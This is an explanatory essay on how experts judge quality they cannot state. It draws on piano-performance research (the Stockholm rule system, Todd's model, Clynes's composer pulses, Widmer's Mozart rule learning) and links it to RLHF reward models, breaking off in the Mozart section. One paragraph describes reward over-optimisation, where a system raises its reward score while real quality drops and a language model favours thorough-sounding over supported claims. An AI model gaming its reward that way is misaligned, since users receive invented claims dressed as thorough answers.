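# Learning quality standards that experts recognise but cannot specify

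## What it means to recognise quality without being able to specify it

Experts in many fields can tell good work from bad more reliably than they can explain the difference. A piano teacher hears within a few bars that a phrase is lifeless, and an editor knows that a paragraph is weak before finding the reason. Such experts have a *tacit standard*, a standard of quality that they apply reliably enough to be useful but cannot fully state. Tacit standards are difficult to teach to artificial intelligence systems because engineers normally train a system by giving it correct answers to copy or a score to raise, and nobody has written down what makes an answer correct or how to compute the score. The system has to learn the standard from the experts' own work and from their judgements of other work.

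Piano playing is unusually well suited to studying the difficulty of specifying quality that experts can recognise. A pianist turns a written score into a performance by choosing timing, loudness, articulation and pedalling, which is called *expressive rendering*. A piano with sensors records when each key goes down, how fast, and when it comes up, so the performance an expert judges is available as a table of numbers. Researchers have spent decades writing rules for expressive rendering, and later training models on it, and have tested the results on listeners. The same difficulty arises in creative writing, business proposals and research plans, which are much harder to measure.

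### One piece played twice

For their 2010 paper *Dynamic Emotional and Neural Responses to Music Depend on Performance Expression*, Chapin, Jantzen and colleagues made two versions of a Chopin étude, Op. 10 No. 3 in E major. For one, a piano student played it on a digital piano as she would at a concert. For the other, a computer gave every note exactly the starting time and length in the notation, removed the pedal, and set every note's *velocity* to 64. (Velocity records how fast a key went down, on a scale from 0 to 127, and is used as a stand-in for loudness.) The researchers matched the average tempo and average loudness, so both versions last 3 minutes 36 seconds. The versions have the same pitches and harmonies, but only the student's has expressive timing, changes in loudness and pedalling.

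Listeners respond to that difference. Twenty-one students, most of them chosen for their strong reactions to music, moved a cursor to show what they felt as they listened. For 19 of them, the intensity of feeling rose and fell with the pianist's tempo. The average correlation was 0.50, and the ratings lagged the music by about seven seconds. However, the students were reporting emotion, and a listener can be moved by a performance that a teacher would say needs more practice.

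The basic measure of expressive timing is the *inter-onset interval*, the time from the start of one note to the start of the next. *On music performance, theories, measurement and diversity* (Timmers and Honing, 2002) gives these intervals for the opening of a Brahms theme as a professional pianist played it. The "strict" column below shows what the intervals would be if the pace of the first note were kept throughout.

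| Melody note | Notated length (eighth notes) | Strict playing (ms) | Pianist (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 680 | 680 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1020 | 1020 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 340 | 498 |
| 4 | 2 | 1360 | 1461 |

The first two notes match to the millisecond, but the third lasts nearly 50% longer than the notation implies, and the fourth about 7% longer. A listener would probably hear a slight lingering but be unable to say how long it was. The pattern also depends on how one measures it. The largest relative lengthenings of individual notes in this performance fall on the ornaments, which are the shortest notes. If one measures beats instead, they gradually get shorter and then longer again over each phrase. Anyone who feeds such data to a learning system has to choose between these descriptions, and the choice makes some regularities easy to find and hides others.

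Timing is only part of it. *Sounding Out Reconstruction Error-Based Evaluation of Generative Models of Expressive Performance* (2024) defines four quantities that researchers commonly compute from a recording:

- **Tempo** is the played inter-onset interval divided by the notated one, in seconds per beat.
- **Dynamics** is the average velocity of the notes that start together.
- **Timing**, in a narrower sense than usual, is how many milliseconds each note of a chord falls before or after the chord's average onset. Pianists often let the melody note arrive a little early.
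- **Articulation** is the base-2 logarithm of a note's played length divided by its notated length at the current tempo. A note held for its full value scores 0, a note cut to half its length scores −1, and a note that overlaps the next one scores above 0.

None of the four covers the pedal, which keeps the strings ringing after the keys come up, or phrasing, the shaping of a run of notes into one gesture. *This Time with Feeling* (2018) treats phrasing as partly a joint effect of timing and dynamics. The Chopin recording supports this, since the student's smoothed tempo and loudness curves correlated at 0.87, showing that she was shaping them together.

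### What the score leaves open

A score leaves out much of what a performer does. Players deliberately depart from its timing, as *This Time with Feeling* points out, and from the 1800s onwards classical musicians did so regularly, calling it rubato. Loudness markings are even less precise, because how loud "loud" should be depends on conventions that aren't in the score. Two pianists can agree about where the phrases of the Brahms theme begin and end and still play them differently. Timmers and Honing describe one pianist who shortened some notes and lengthened others to compensate, often playing the notes of a chord slightly apart, and another who changed tempo gradually and kept the notes together.

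Players do not notice some of their departures from the notation. In an experiment by Penel and Drake that Timmers and Honing discuss, musicians adjusted the note lengths in a passage until it sounded strictly even, but the lengths they chose were unequal. For instance, they stretched the last of a group of short notes because it tends to sound too short. A pianist can therefore depart measurably from the score while hearing regular time, and could hardly report a rule for doing so.

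The University of Texas' *Fine Discriminations*, a page about expert music teaching, describes teachers who have so vivid a sound in mind that they notice very small departures from it. It also describes them as saying clearly what they hear, so experts' inability to explain their judgements is easy to exaggerate. But these teachers are explaining how to correct a particular note in a particular bar, which is different from stating a general rule that would have predicted the correction.

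General instructions are less effective. According to *Designing a Multimodal Viewer for Piano Performance Analysis* (2025), pupils interpret phrases such as "relax your tension" in different ways and miss the teacher's meaning. That study rests on interviews with a single piano professor, though its finding will surprise few people who have taken lessons. Teachers' written comments do not fully match their ratings either. *How does the teacher rate?* (2024) compares piano teachers' ratings with the tone of their comments, as scored by software, and reports a correlation of 0.66, which means that tone accounts for about 44% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the unexplained variation must come from the software, and tone is only a small part of what a comment contains.

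### Knowing more than one can tell

The best-known statement on the subject is Michael Polanyi's, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face from a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi had already proposed an explanation in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). When we recognise a face or balance on a bicycle, we attend to the whole and rely on the details, which we know only through what they contribute to it. If we turn our attention to the details, we lose our grasp of the whole, just as repeating the word "table" twenty times makes it stop meaning anything.

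Polanyi thought skills could be partly analysed. He accepted that motion studies can identify muscular movements the performer could not have named, and that this helps in training. But a learner who has mastered each movement must still find the knack of putting them together. Similarly, he argued that an instruction works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and that through this effort the pupil discovers what the teacher could not tell them.

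In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that knowing how to do something is not a stock of known facts. He imagines a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end.

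Philosophers have since contested this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's reply that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a pupil whose instructor points at a swimmer and says "that is a way you could swim" may correctly believe this and still sink. Defenders answer that one must know the fact in a specially practical way, which critics find obscure or even circular. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make this practical way of knowing precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the machine can already perform.

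The dispute matters less for machine learning than one might expect, since both sides agree that hearing the sentence is not enough. Still, Pavese's version suggests that the advice to "let the melody sing" can help only a system that can already pick out the melody and make it louder than the rest.

### Three claims that are often run together

"You can't write down what makes it good" may mean that the expert cannot state the standard, that nobody could, or that there is no stable standard to state. Each meaning leads to different expectations of a system that tries to learn the standard.

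Suppose that a rule for quality exists and the expert just cannot state it. Polanyi cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect a shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. The experimenters knew the rule because they had chosen the syllables. If taste in piano playing were like this, someone with good measurements could find the rule that the pianist cannot report. A model trained on the pianist's choices would predict new choices well, and a short formula would predict them roughly as well as a large neural network.

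The claim that nobody could state the standard is much stronger, and Ryle did not make it. He thought one could always explain a skilled person's success "in principle, if not in practice". A trained network is a long list of numbers that fully determines its outputs, so if it reproduces an expert's verdicts, somebody has, in a sense, written the standard down. The claim must therefore mean that no statement of the standard exists that a person could read and apply. If that is true, a large model given enough examples should predict the expert's verdicts on new work, and every short set of rules should do clearly worse. Even a wide gap would not prove the claim, because someone may later find a better set of rules.

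If no stable standard exists, the same judge will give different verdicts on the same performance on different days. No model can then predict the verdicts well, and collecting more of them will not help much. Consistency can be measured by asking people to rate the same performance twice. Chapin and colleagues had listeners rate the pianist's étude before and after a brain scan. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62 on average for the intensity of what the listeners felt, but only 0.46 for how positive or negative it was. Judgements of quality are probably also more consistent on some questions than on others.

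Judges who are each perfectly consistent may still disagree because they want different things, and this can look like instability. A model given each judge's identity should then predict their verdicts well, while a model trained on the pooled verdicts should do badly. Timmers and Honing reject the idea that a piece has one ideal performance, as does Meissner (2021) in *Theoretical Framework for Facilitating Young Musicians’ Learning of Expressive Performance*. The standard can still be quite strict, because there may be many good ways to play a phrase but far more bad ones.

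Most real standards are probably part noise and part something that careful measurement would expose. A model's poor accuracy alone is not enough to determine which part is responsible. That also requires knowing how consistent each judge is and how far the judges agree with each other.

### What an expert can give a model

An expert who cannot state a standard can still supply three kinds of evidence of it: *demonstrations*, which are examples of expert work for the model to imitate; *verdicts* on other work, either as ratings or as choices between two items; and *stated criteria*, however partial. This list is close to Ryle's account of how people learn skills, through exercises that a teacher corrects with criticism and inspires with examples and precepts.

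Demonstrations hold the most detail. Even the four notes of Brahms in the table include four exact timings, and a full recording includes thousands. But a demonstration shows only what the expert did. It does not show which departures from the score mattered, which happened only because a finger was late, or how much worse the alternatives would have been.

A verdict on which of two items is better carries at most one bit of information, but people can give it quickly, even about work they could never have produced. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, Lambert says that one of the core intuitions behind using preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. With ratings, one judge's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Comparisons avoid this problem but don't show whether both items were poor.

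Stated criteria cover many cases in a few words, and developers have begun to use written lists of them (rubrics) directly in training. Ryle's chess player illustrates their weakness. Young, a writer on learning, argued in a January 2026 essay that the rules of taste people can state apply to few cases and have too many exceptions to help anyone who lacks a feel for them. This is opinion, but it fits what piano teachers report.

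Experiments with human pupils offer some evidence on which kind works best. In one study in Meissner's review, playing an example or giving a metaphor to 60 wind players aged 11 to 13 changed their dynamics, tempo and note lengths more than concrete instructions did. Another experiment, with older players, found all three methods effective, though concrete instructions took considerably more practice time. A comparison among 51 children found no difference. Perhaps the most suggestive result is that musicians who could put into words what they had heard in a model performance were more likely to reproduce it, especially where the playing was unusual for its style. Words seem to help by showing a learner what to notice in an example. It is unclear how much of this applies to neural networks, since a child can already hear a musical phrase before the lesson begins.

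### From verdicts to a score

Language-model developers rely heavily on people's verdicts, through a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), because, according to Lambert, nobody can write a formula for what people want from an answer. A model produces two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. After collecting many thousands of these choices, engineers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer. It takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at the new answers. The same procedure would work for piano performances, with sheet music in place of the request.

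People supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If items A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula also works backwards, so if 70% of judges prefer A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Gaps also add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 84% of the time, which anyone with the data can check.

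Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. Each correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the performance people rejected. That probability is 27% if the model scored the preferred performance 1 point higher than the other, and 73% if it scored the preferred one 1 point lower.

The formula places every item on one scale and assumes that all judges share it. Suppose seven of ten judges prefer the pianist with gradual tempo changes. All ten may find the choice close, and each would pick that pianist seven times in ten. Or seven may always pick that pianist and three never would, because the three belong to a different school of playing. In both cases, the formula returns a gap of 0.85, and a system trained to raise the score will move towards the playing that the majority preferred.

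Judges who are each consistent can also have combined preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose one judge ranks three performances A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The formula fits these preferences best by giving all three performances the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course on the subject, adds that people's preferences drift while they are labelling and depend on how the question is put. Lambert attributes many of RLHF's persistent biases to reducing many qualities to one number.

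Tacit standards matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because much of what people want from these systems is itself a tacit standard. Honesty and good judgement are easier to recognise in an answer than to define, and RLHF is attractive largely because it seems to make defining them unnecessary. But the system learns to raise the score its reward model gives. Imagine a reward model for piano playing that rewards smoothly connected notes and ignores whether the harmonies stay clear. Training would do nothing to improve clarity where it is unrelated to smoothness, and would sacrifice it where the two conflict. A heavier pedal, for example, connects the notes and raises the score but blurs the chords into each other. With enough training this becomes *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising as the playing gets worse. The same can happen to a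 language model if its reward model favours answers that sound thorough and does not distinguish supported claims from invented ones.

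## Performance rules tuned by a violinist's ear: the Stockholm system

From the late 1970s, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (KTH) wrote rules for playing a score expressively. They based the rules mainly on the judgments of one person, the violinist and teacher Lars Frydén, whereas reward models learn from the judgments of many people.

The project began with a singing synthesiser that produced excellent vowels. *A Quantitative Rule System for Musical Performance* (Friberg, 1995) reports that when KTH put it under computer control in 1977, its performances of whole melodies lacked something of great musical importance. Johan Sundberg, a researcher at KTH, began working with Frydén in 1978, and they wrote their first rules in a text-to-speech program. Anders Friberg joined in 1984 and wrote its successor, Director Musices, which reads a coded score and sends a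 synthesiser the timing and loudness of every note.

### Asking for corrections instead of principles

The team called its method *analysis by synthesis*, a term from speech research. One of them would suggest a rule, such as playing short notes a little shorter than written. They gave the rule exact numbers, the computer played a melody with it, and Frydén said what was wrong. They changed the rule and replayed the melody until he was satisfied, then tried the rule on other music. To find how an effect should depend on a variable such as note length, they looked for the right amount at two extremes and drew a straight line between them. If the line sounded wrong, they tried a curve.

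In *Studies of Music Performance*, Sundberg, Frydén and Anders Askenfelt (1983) give two reasons why they didn't start by measuring good performances and looking for patterns. Earlier measurements had shown that playing is extremely complex, so the rules behind it were probably numerous and entangled, and finding them would take a great deal of data. Frydén's experience as a teacher and player had also given him hypotheses that they could test straight away. Friberg adds that when a pianist lengthens a note, several principles could each explain it, and the recording may not show which one does.

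This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of learning from an expert who cannot state his standard. Frydén only had to hear whether a version was too much or too little, and the others could look for the number, such as the 16.5 milliseconds that a 200-millisecond note should lose. But he also proposed rules himself and broke the task down into parts, so he supplied stated criteria as well as the verdicts that decided which criteria were kept.

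Two of the existing rules depended on chords and so could not apply to atonal music, which has no key. For this music, Frydén proposed making notes louder and longer wherever successive notes lie close together in pitch. The team applied this and other rules to three modern piano excerpts and four randomly generated melodies. Listeners almost unanimously preferred the results to versions played exactly as written, and the preference was even stronger for the random melodies. Friberg admits that the reason Frydén's rule works is "still rather obscure".

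Getting the amount of each effect right mattered as much as finding the rules. Sundberg reports that even a slight exaggeration made an effect embarrassing, and that the useful amount seemed to be "just noticeable but not identifiable". If that is right, listeners would miss an effect that was removed but could not say what it was, which helps to explain why musicians cannot report what they do.

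### What the rules say

By 1995 the system had about two dozen rules. Several adjust tuning or vibrato, so they are no use on a piano. *Generative Rules for Music Performance* (Friberg, 1991) gives exact formulas for many of the rules.

*Duration contrast* makes short notes shorter and softer, so that the difference between long and short is easier to hear. It affects notes lasting between 30 and 600 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond note loses 16.5 milliseconds and 0.825 decibels, and a 400-millisecond note loses 10.5 milliseconds and 0.525 decibels. The reductions are zero at 30 and 600 milliseconds, and the program interpolates linearly between these four points.

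*Harmonic charge* draws attention to chords that are remote from the home key. It starts from a number for each note that reflects how unexpected the note is. In the key of C, the note C has 0, G has 1, D has 2, A has 3, E has 4 and B has 5, and the most remote note, D flat, has 6.5. The charge of a chord combines the numbers for its three notes:

charge = 2 × (root/2 + third/3 + fifth/6) − 3

The home chord, C–E–G, has a charge of 2 × (0 + 4/3 + 1/6) − 3 = 0. The chord G–B–D has a charge of 2 × (1/2 + 5/3 + 2/6) − 3 = 2. The rule lengthens every note over a chord by 2 milliseconds times the square root of the chord's charge, and lengthens the first note over a new chord by a further 8 milliseconds times the same root. The first note over the G chord therefore gains about 14 milliseconds. The rule also makes the music gradually louder and slower before a more remote chord, starting at most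 1.9 seconds ahead.

*Phrase arch* raises the tempo at the start of a phrase and lowers it at the end, and the loudness changes with the tempo. The changes in note length follow a quadratic curve, so halfway through a slowing-down the notes have stretched by only a quarter of the final amount. The user can choose where the turning point falls, how much longer the last note becomes, and whether the arch covers short phrases or the longer ones they make up. Phrase arch and harmonic charge produce partly opposite phrasing, and Friberg advises against using them together.

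Each rule has a strength, k, which multiplies its effect. The rule is off when k is 0 and has its normal strength when k is 1, a level the team chose with many rules running at once. A negative k inverts the rule, so duration contrast makes short notes longer. Inverted rules can sound bizarre, and listeners usually notice them much more than the same rules applied normally. People seem to be worse at hearing that a note is lengthened where they expect it to be.

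When several rules affect the same note, the program adds up their effects. Suppose a 400-millisecond note is followed by a 200-millisecond note and then another long one. (These lengths are illustrative, but the changes are the published ones for k = 1.) Duration contrast shortens the first two notes. Another rule, *double duration*, applies because the first note is exactly twice as long as the second. It lengthens the short note by 12%, or 24 milliseconds, and shortens the long one before it by the same amount.

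| Rules switched on | Long note (ms) | Short note (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Duration contrast | 389.5 | 183.5 | 2.12 |
| Double duration | 376 | 224 | 1.68 |
| Both | 365.5 | 207.5 | 1.76 |

The two rules change the short note's length in opposite directions, and double duration has the larger effect. Raising k to 2 for duration contrast would shorten the note to 191 milliseconds, while setting it to −1 would lengthen the note to 240.5. Each rule works independently of the other. Friberg reports that this sometimes has unwanted results, for example when a rule meant for a small detail changes the overall tempo.

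A musician also has to mark the phrases and chords in the score by hand before the program starts. Deciding where a phrase ends is part of interpreting a piece, so the rules never had to capture that part of the standard.

### What other musicians thought

Because only a few people had shaped the rules, the team tested whether other listeners agreed with them. The first listening tests applied the rules in fixed amounts, many of them barely audible, but many of the rules still improved the performance, especially when several were applied together. In a test of how to mark the ends of phrases, 15 people preferred the rule's version in 70% of comparisons.

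The team had devised a rule for tuning several instruments playing together, but to their surprise listeners preferred standard piano tuning. Friberg suspects that people accept an unusual tuning only if it is right on every note. Timing rules have a similar problem, because one wrongly lengthened note can lead some listeners to reject a rule that is right everywhere else in the excerpt.

The most informative test let professional musicians set k. They adjusted each of six rules three times to the strength they liked best. On average, they wanted four of the six. They set duration contrast to about zero, meaning they preferred the music without it. The excerpt contained notes in the same 2:1 ratio as the table above, where the double duration rule does the opposite. The team concluded that this was the cause and rewrote duration contrast to leave such pairs alone. The explanation is plausible,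 but it came after the result, and only a new preference test could confirm it. The other rejected rule, which stresses notes that are unexpected over the current chord, failed because of a single musician, who may have made a mistake.

Because the musicians repeated their settings, the results help to distinguish inconsistency in each musician's judgments from disagreement between musicians. The musicians had stable but different standards for two rules, on the ends of phrases and on pauses in melodic leaps. Each musician chose much the same strength every time, but one musician's choice could be as much as 2.5 times another's. For the other four rules, some musicians clearly approved, a few disapproved, and the rest varied a good deal from one attempt to the next.

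It is less clear how much musical training matters. In one experiment, with melodies lasting 7 to 18 seconds, musicians noticed much smaller effects than non-musicians did, and some non-musicians missed even the largest. In another, with excerpts of 3 to 6 seconds and more practice, the two groups differed only on tuning, so part of an expert ear may be knowing what to listen for.

### Matching real pianists

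A rule that improves a performance may still be a poor description of what pianists do. In another study from 1995, Friberg fitted the phrase arch rule alone to 28 performances of the first nine bars of Schumann's *Träumerei*. The fit was reasonable, but it used 18 parameters, and he did not test whether the settings suited any other piece.

Kroiss (2000) tried all the rules on far more music, using a Viennese pianist's performances of several complete Mozart sonatas. He searched for the values of k that would best reproduce them, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best settings found so far. No single set of values fitted the performances better than his baseline.

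In 2003, Sundberg and colleagues tried a much smaller task, adjusting the rules by hand to match a pianist's timing of the melody in the first 20 bars of a slow Mozart movement. They could not find one value of k for phrase arch that worked throughout, so they set the strengths separately for each phrase. Phrase arch was usually the most useful rule, and duration contrast often helped only when inverted. Zanon and De Poli fitted the same performance by computer that year and got considerably different strengths. The studies divided the music differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, two careful attempts produced different values of k, which makes it hard to treat those values as a record of what the pianist was doing.

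Kroiss's result is the most damaging of these because he used the most music, but it shows only that no fixed setting of the rules described how one pianist played Mozart. A performance can be good without resembling that pianist's, and Kroiss did not ask listeners which settings sounded good.

### Todd's single rule

Neil Todd took almost the opposite approach to KTH's, working from measurements of pianists. He proposed that one rule could produce both tempo and loudness from the phrase structure. A piece divides into long phrases, which divide into shorter ones. At every level, the player gets faster and louder towards the middle of a phrase and slower and softer towards its end. Todd's program adds the levels together, so the music slows most where a long phrase and a short one end together. Tempo determines loudness, on the principle "the faster, the louder", with intensity proportional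 to the square of the tempo.

Windsor and Clarke (1997), in *Expressive Timing and Dynamics in Real and Artificial Musical Performances*, had a professional pianist play the first 16 bars of a Schubert impromptu twice, and compared Todd's model with the second performance. Comparing the pianist's first performance with his second shows how much of his playing was repeatable, and therefore how well a model could reasonably be expected to do. The table gives the share of the variation in the second performance that each version explains (R²).

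| Version | Timing | Loudness |
|---|---|---|
| The pianist's first performance | 0.848 | 0.719 |
| Todd's model, all phrase levels equal | 0.299 | 0.086 |
| Todd's model, best weights found for each | 0.426 | 0.201 |

Even with weights chosen to suit this performance, the model explained only half as much of the variation in timing as the pianist's own repeat did, and less than a third as much of the variation in loudness. The weights that best fit the timing emphasised the shortest phrases, while those that best fit the loudness emphasised the longer ones. When Windsor and Clarke used the timing weights for loudness, R² for loudness fell to 0.015. The pianist seems to have shaped small groups of notes with timing and large sections with loudness, which a single rule linking the two cannot reproduce.

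They then examined the *residuals*, the differences between the actual performance and the model's predictions. Melody notes that began bars and half-bars tended to be longer than predicted, and some were also louder. Under Todd's rule, a note should get softer as the tempo slows, so the pianist was doing something else here, probably accenting individual notes. A comparison with perfectly even playing would not have separated these accents from the rise and fall of the phrase.

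Clarke and Windsor later tested the model on listeners. Two pianists and the model each played the opening of Mozart's sonata K. 331 with two different phrasings. Listeners could tell the pianists' versions apart, especially when they could hear the changes in loudness, but they could not hear the intended phrasing in the model's. At one point the pianists emphasised an unexpected short note that led into a new phrase, while the model played it softest of all because it came at the beginning of the phrase. The model did better with a simple eight-bar melody. In an earlier experiment that Windsor and Clarke mention, it sometimes conveyed the grouping of notes better than skilled performers did, but the clearest performances were not always the most pleasing, so making the structure clear is evidently only part of playing well.

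### Clynes and the composers' pulses

Manfred Clynes, a neuroscientist, inventor and musician, relied on his own ear even more than the KTH team relied on Frydén's. He believed that each great composer has a characteristic *pulse*, a repeating pattern of timing and loudness. He had first asked musicians, including the cellist Pablo Casals, to press a sensor rhythmically while imagining a piece, and found that the pressure curves differed from composer to composer. He then adjusted computer performances until they sounded right to him. For four equal notes by Beethoven, he arrived at lengths of 106, 89, 96 and 111% of the notated value, with relative amplitudes of 1.00, 0.39, 0.83 and 0.81. For Mozart, the lengths are 105, 95, 105 and 95%, and the amplitudes fall much more sharply after the first note.

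In *Expressive Microstructure in Music*, Repp (1989) tested the pulses on one piece each by Beethoven, Haydn, Mozart and Schubert. Clynes supplied five versions of each piece, one with each composer's pulse and one intended to have none. Sixteen listeners, including Repp, rated each pulsed version from −5 to +5 against the neutral one. Clynes then pointed out that the right pulse might not be the prettiest, especially to inexperienced listeners, and that Beethoven's was rather rough. Repp therefore repeated the test with 13 new listeners and better sound, and asked them how well each version captured the composer's characteristic expression.

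| Piece by | Own pulse, first test | Best other pulse | Own pulse, second test | Best other pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | −1.13 | 2.25 (Haydn) | −3.08 | 0.15 (Haydn) |
| Haydn | 1.69 | 0.69 (Mozart) | 0.15 | 1.62 (Beethoven) |
| Mozart | 1.56 | 1.56 (Haydn) | 0.62 | 1.54 (Haydn) |
| Schubert | 1.94 | 1.19 (Haydn) | 0.77 | 0.69 (Haydn) |

The first test was fairly encouraging. The composer's own pulse came top or equal top in three of the four pieces, and listeners liked Schubert's pulse only in Schubert. The second test should have suited the theory better, but only Schubert's pulse came top in its own piece, and by a small margin. Listeners with more musical experience were not reliably more likely to prefer the right pulse in either test. With only one piece per composer, these experiments can't show whether a pulse suits Schubert or just happens to suit a particular piece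 by him.

Later results conflicted. Thompson found that listeners did prefer Beethoven's pulse in the same Beethoven recordings. Clynes reported in 1995 that famous pianists, music students and non-musicians all preferred the correct pulses, but other researchers had difficulty reproducing such findings. Clynes may have been hearing something real in Schubert, but he is much less likely to have found a pattern that applies to everything a composer wrote.

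### Rules, strengths or the expert?

The evidence counts most strongly against fixed strengths for the rules. Musicians who approved of a rule wanted it in very different amounts, and a single Mozart movement needed different amounts from phrase to phrase. Strengths also depend on mood, and duration contrast was particularly good at distinguishing happy performances from sad ones. One setting of k can at best describe one acceptable performance among many. Sundberg had not claimed more. His 1983 paper warns that a performance that always obeyed the rules might become boring, and says musicians should break them when they have something particular to communicate.

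Letting the strengths of the rules vary helps only partly. Friberg describes the user of the program as a "meta-performer", who creates different performances by choosing rules and their strengths. But the system has no rule for deciding that one phrase needs a stronger arch than the next, so someone must still judge this by ear. Ryle's chess player had the same problem with his maxims. A separate setting for every phrase also makes the rules so flexible that a close fit to a performance is weak evidence for them.

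The individual rules did better in the tests. Most of the six that the musicians adjusted improved the music, according to people who had not helped write them. Some rules are too blunt. One is meant to hurry rising melodies, but it shortens any note with a lower note before it and a higher one after. Adding up the effects is also too simple where rules conflict. The team fixed some of these faults by making rules more specific. For example, they combined several ideas into a 14-part rule that finds the small gestures in a melody and separates them with tiny pauses. In a preliminary check, Frydén judged about 90% of the pauses to be in suitable places, but he was not an independent judge.

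Relying on one expert did less harm to the Stockholm system than to Clynes's work, probably because Frydén's ideas went into separate rules that other musicians could strengthen, weaken or reject. He had the most influence on how large each rule's effect should be. Some of the effects he chose were too small for other listeners to hear, and Friberg thinks the team may have come to prefer smaller effects than other people would because they had known the rules for so long.

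Windsor and Clarke argue that a model can fail as a complete explanation of expression and still be valuable for analysing it. The KTH rules can be defended in the same way. They describe a pianist's phrasing in terms that someone else can reproduce exactly, such as a strong arch and inverted duration contrast, and whatever the description misses remains in the residuals for further study. This is a good defence of the rules as a language for describing performances, but it doesn't help a system that has to decide how to play a new piece, because the language can describe dull performances as easily as good ones. The terms do not seem to be peculiar to Frydén, since a program that later searched recordings of Mozart for regularities found some rules very similar to his.

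## Rules a computer found in Mozart recordings: the Vienna experiments

Gerhard Widmer, a computer scientist in Vienna, gave a computer recordings of a skilled pianist and had it search them for regularities. It learned from these demonstrations alone, without the kind of verdicts that Frydén had supplied in Stockholm. Widmer had tried this in the 1990s, but he admits in *The Musical Expression Project* (2001) that he had little real performance data and relied largely on his own playing. In 1999 he began a much larger project with recordings by concert pianists.

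### Four hours of Mozart

The main recordings were by Roland Batik, a Viennese concert pianist. He played a Bösendorfer SE290, a concert grand that measures every movement of its keys, hammers and pedals. The data covered 13 Mozart sonatas, with more than 106,000 notes lasting about four hours. (One of the 13 is really a fantasia, K. 475, which is probably why *The Batik-plays-Mozart Corpus* (2023) counts twelve sonatas.)

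The piano recorded Batik's playing but not Mozart's score, so Widmer's team developed software to reconstruct the notation from the playing, corrected the results by hand, and matched the played notes to the written ones. They then kept only the melodies, which left 41,116 notes.

The researchers described each note by 29 attributes, such as its length, its position in the scale, the strength of its beat, and the lengths and pitches of its neighbours. The program used these to predict whether Batik would make the note longer or shorter than notated, louder or softer than the one before, and detached or connected. Because the attributes covered only a note and its immediate surroundings, the program could not discover a rule about the shape of a whole phrase.

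### Looking only for what is predictable

Widmer wanted a learning program that found the situations in which the pianist was predictable and made no prediction elsewhere. Many learning programs are designed to account for every example, but he thought this was the wrong aim for music, since nobody expects an artist to be entirely predictable. A program that has to explain every lengthened note will produce spurious rules for notes that the pianist lengthened for reasons the data don't contain.

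His algorithm, PLCG, is named after its main steps: partition, learn, cluster and generalise. To learn when to lengthen a note, it works as follows:

1. It divides the notes into several subsets.
2. It learns a set of rules from each subset. It starts with a rule that has no conditions ("lengthen every note") and adds conditions one at a time, choosing those that exclude many notes Batik did not lengthen and keep many that he did. It stops before the rule is perfect, because a perfect rule would probably be fitting accidents. It then sets aside the notes that the rule covers and looks for another rule among the rest.
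3. It pools the rules from all the subsets and arranges them in a tree, with small groups of very similar rules inside larger and looser groups.
4. It replaces each group with the most specific single rule that covers everything the group's members cover.
5. It selects the most promising rules from the tree.

In an invented example, one subset might produce the rule "lengthen a note on a weak beat if the next note is at least twice as long". Another might produce "lengthen a note on a weak beat if the next note is at least three times as long and the melody is rising". The fourth step would merge them into the first rule, dropping the condition about the rising melody because only one subset produced it. The last step then tests whether the broader rule is accurate enough to keep.

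Combining several models often improves accuracy, but this is usually done by voting, which doesn't produce anything a musician could read. PLCG instead combines the models' rules into one short list. In large-scale tests against standard rule learners such as RIPPER, PLCG consistently found simpler and more precise rules, but they covered fewer cases.

### Two short notes and a long one

PLCG produced 17 rules from the Mozart melodies. The most striking, which Widmer calls TL2, applies when two notes of equal length precede a longer one and the second is on a weak beat. The rule is to lengthen the second note, which slightly delays the long one.

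The rule correctly predicted 1,894 lengthened notes and was wrong 588 times. Its *precision*, the share of its predictions that were right, is 1,894 / 2,482, or 76%. Its *coverage*, the share of all lengthened notes that it predicted, is 14.12%. For comparison, Widmer's figures imply that Batik lengthened about 39% of the notes counted, so picking notes at random would have been right about that often. The table gives the same calculation for two other rules. Both concern an upward leap of more than a perfect fourth from a note on a weak beat, and TL3 also requires that the melody reached that note by a step or a repeated note.

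| Rule | Right | Wrong | Precision | Precision by guessing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL2: lengthen the second of two equal notes before a longer one | 1,894 | 588 | 76% | 39% | 14.1% |
| TL3: lengthen a note before an upward leap | 259 | 132 | 66% | 39% | 1.9% |
| AS3: leave a tiny pause before an upward leap | 1,237 | 400 | 76% | 54% | 5.6% |

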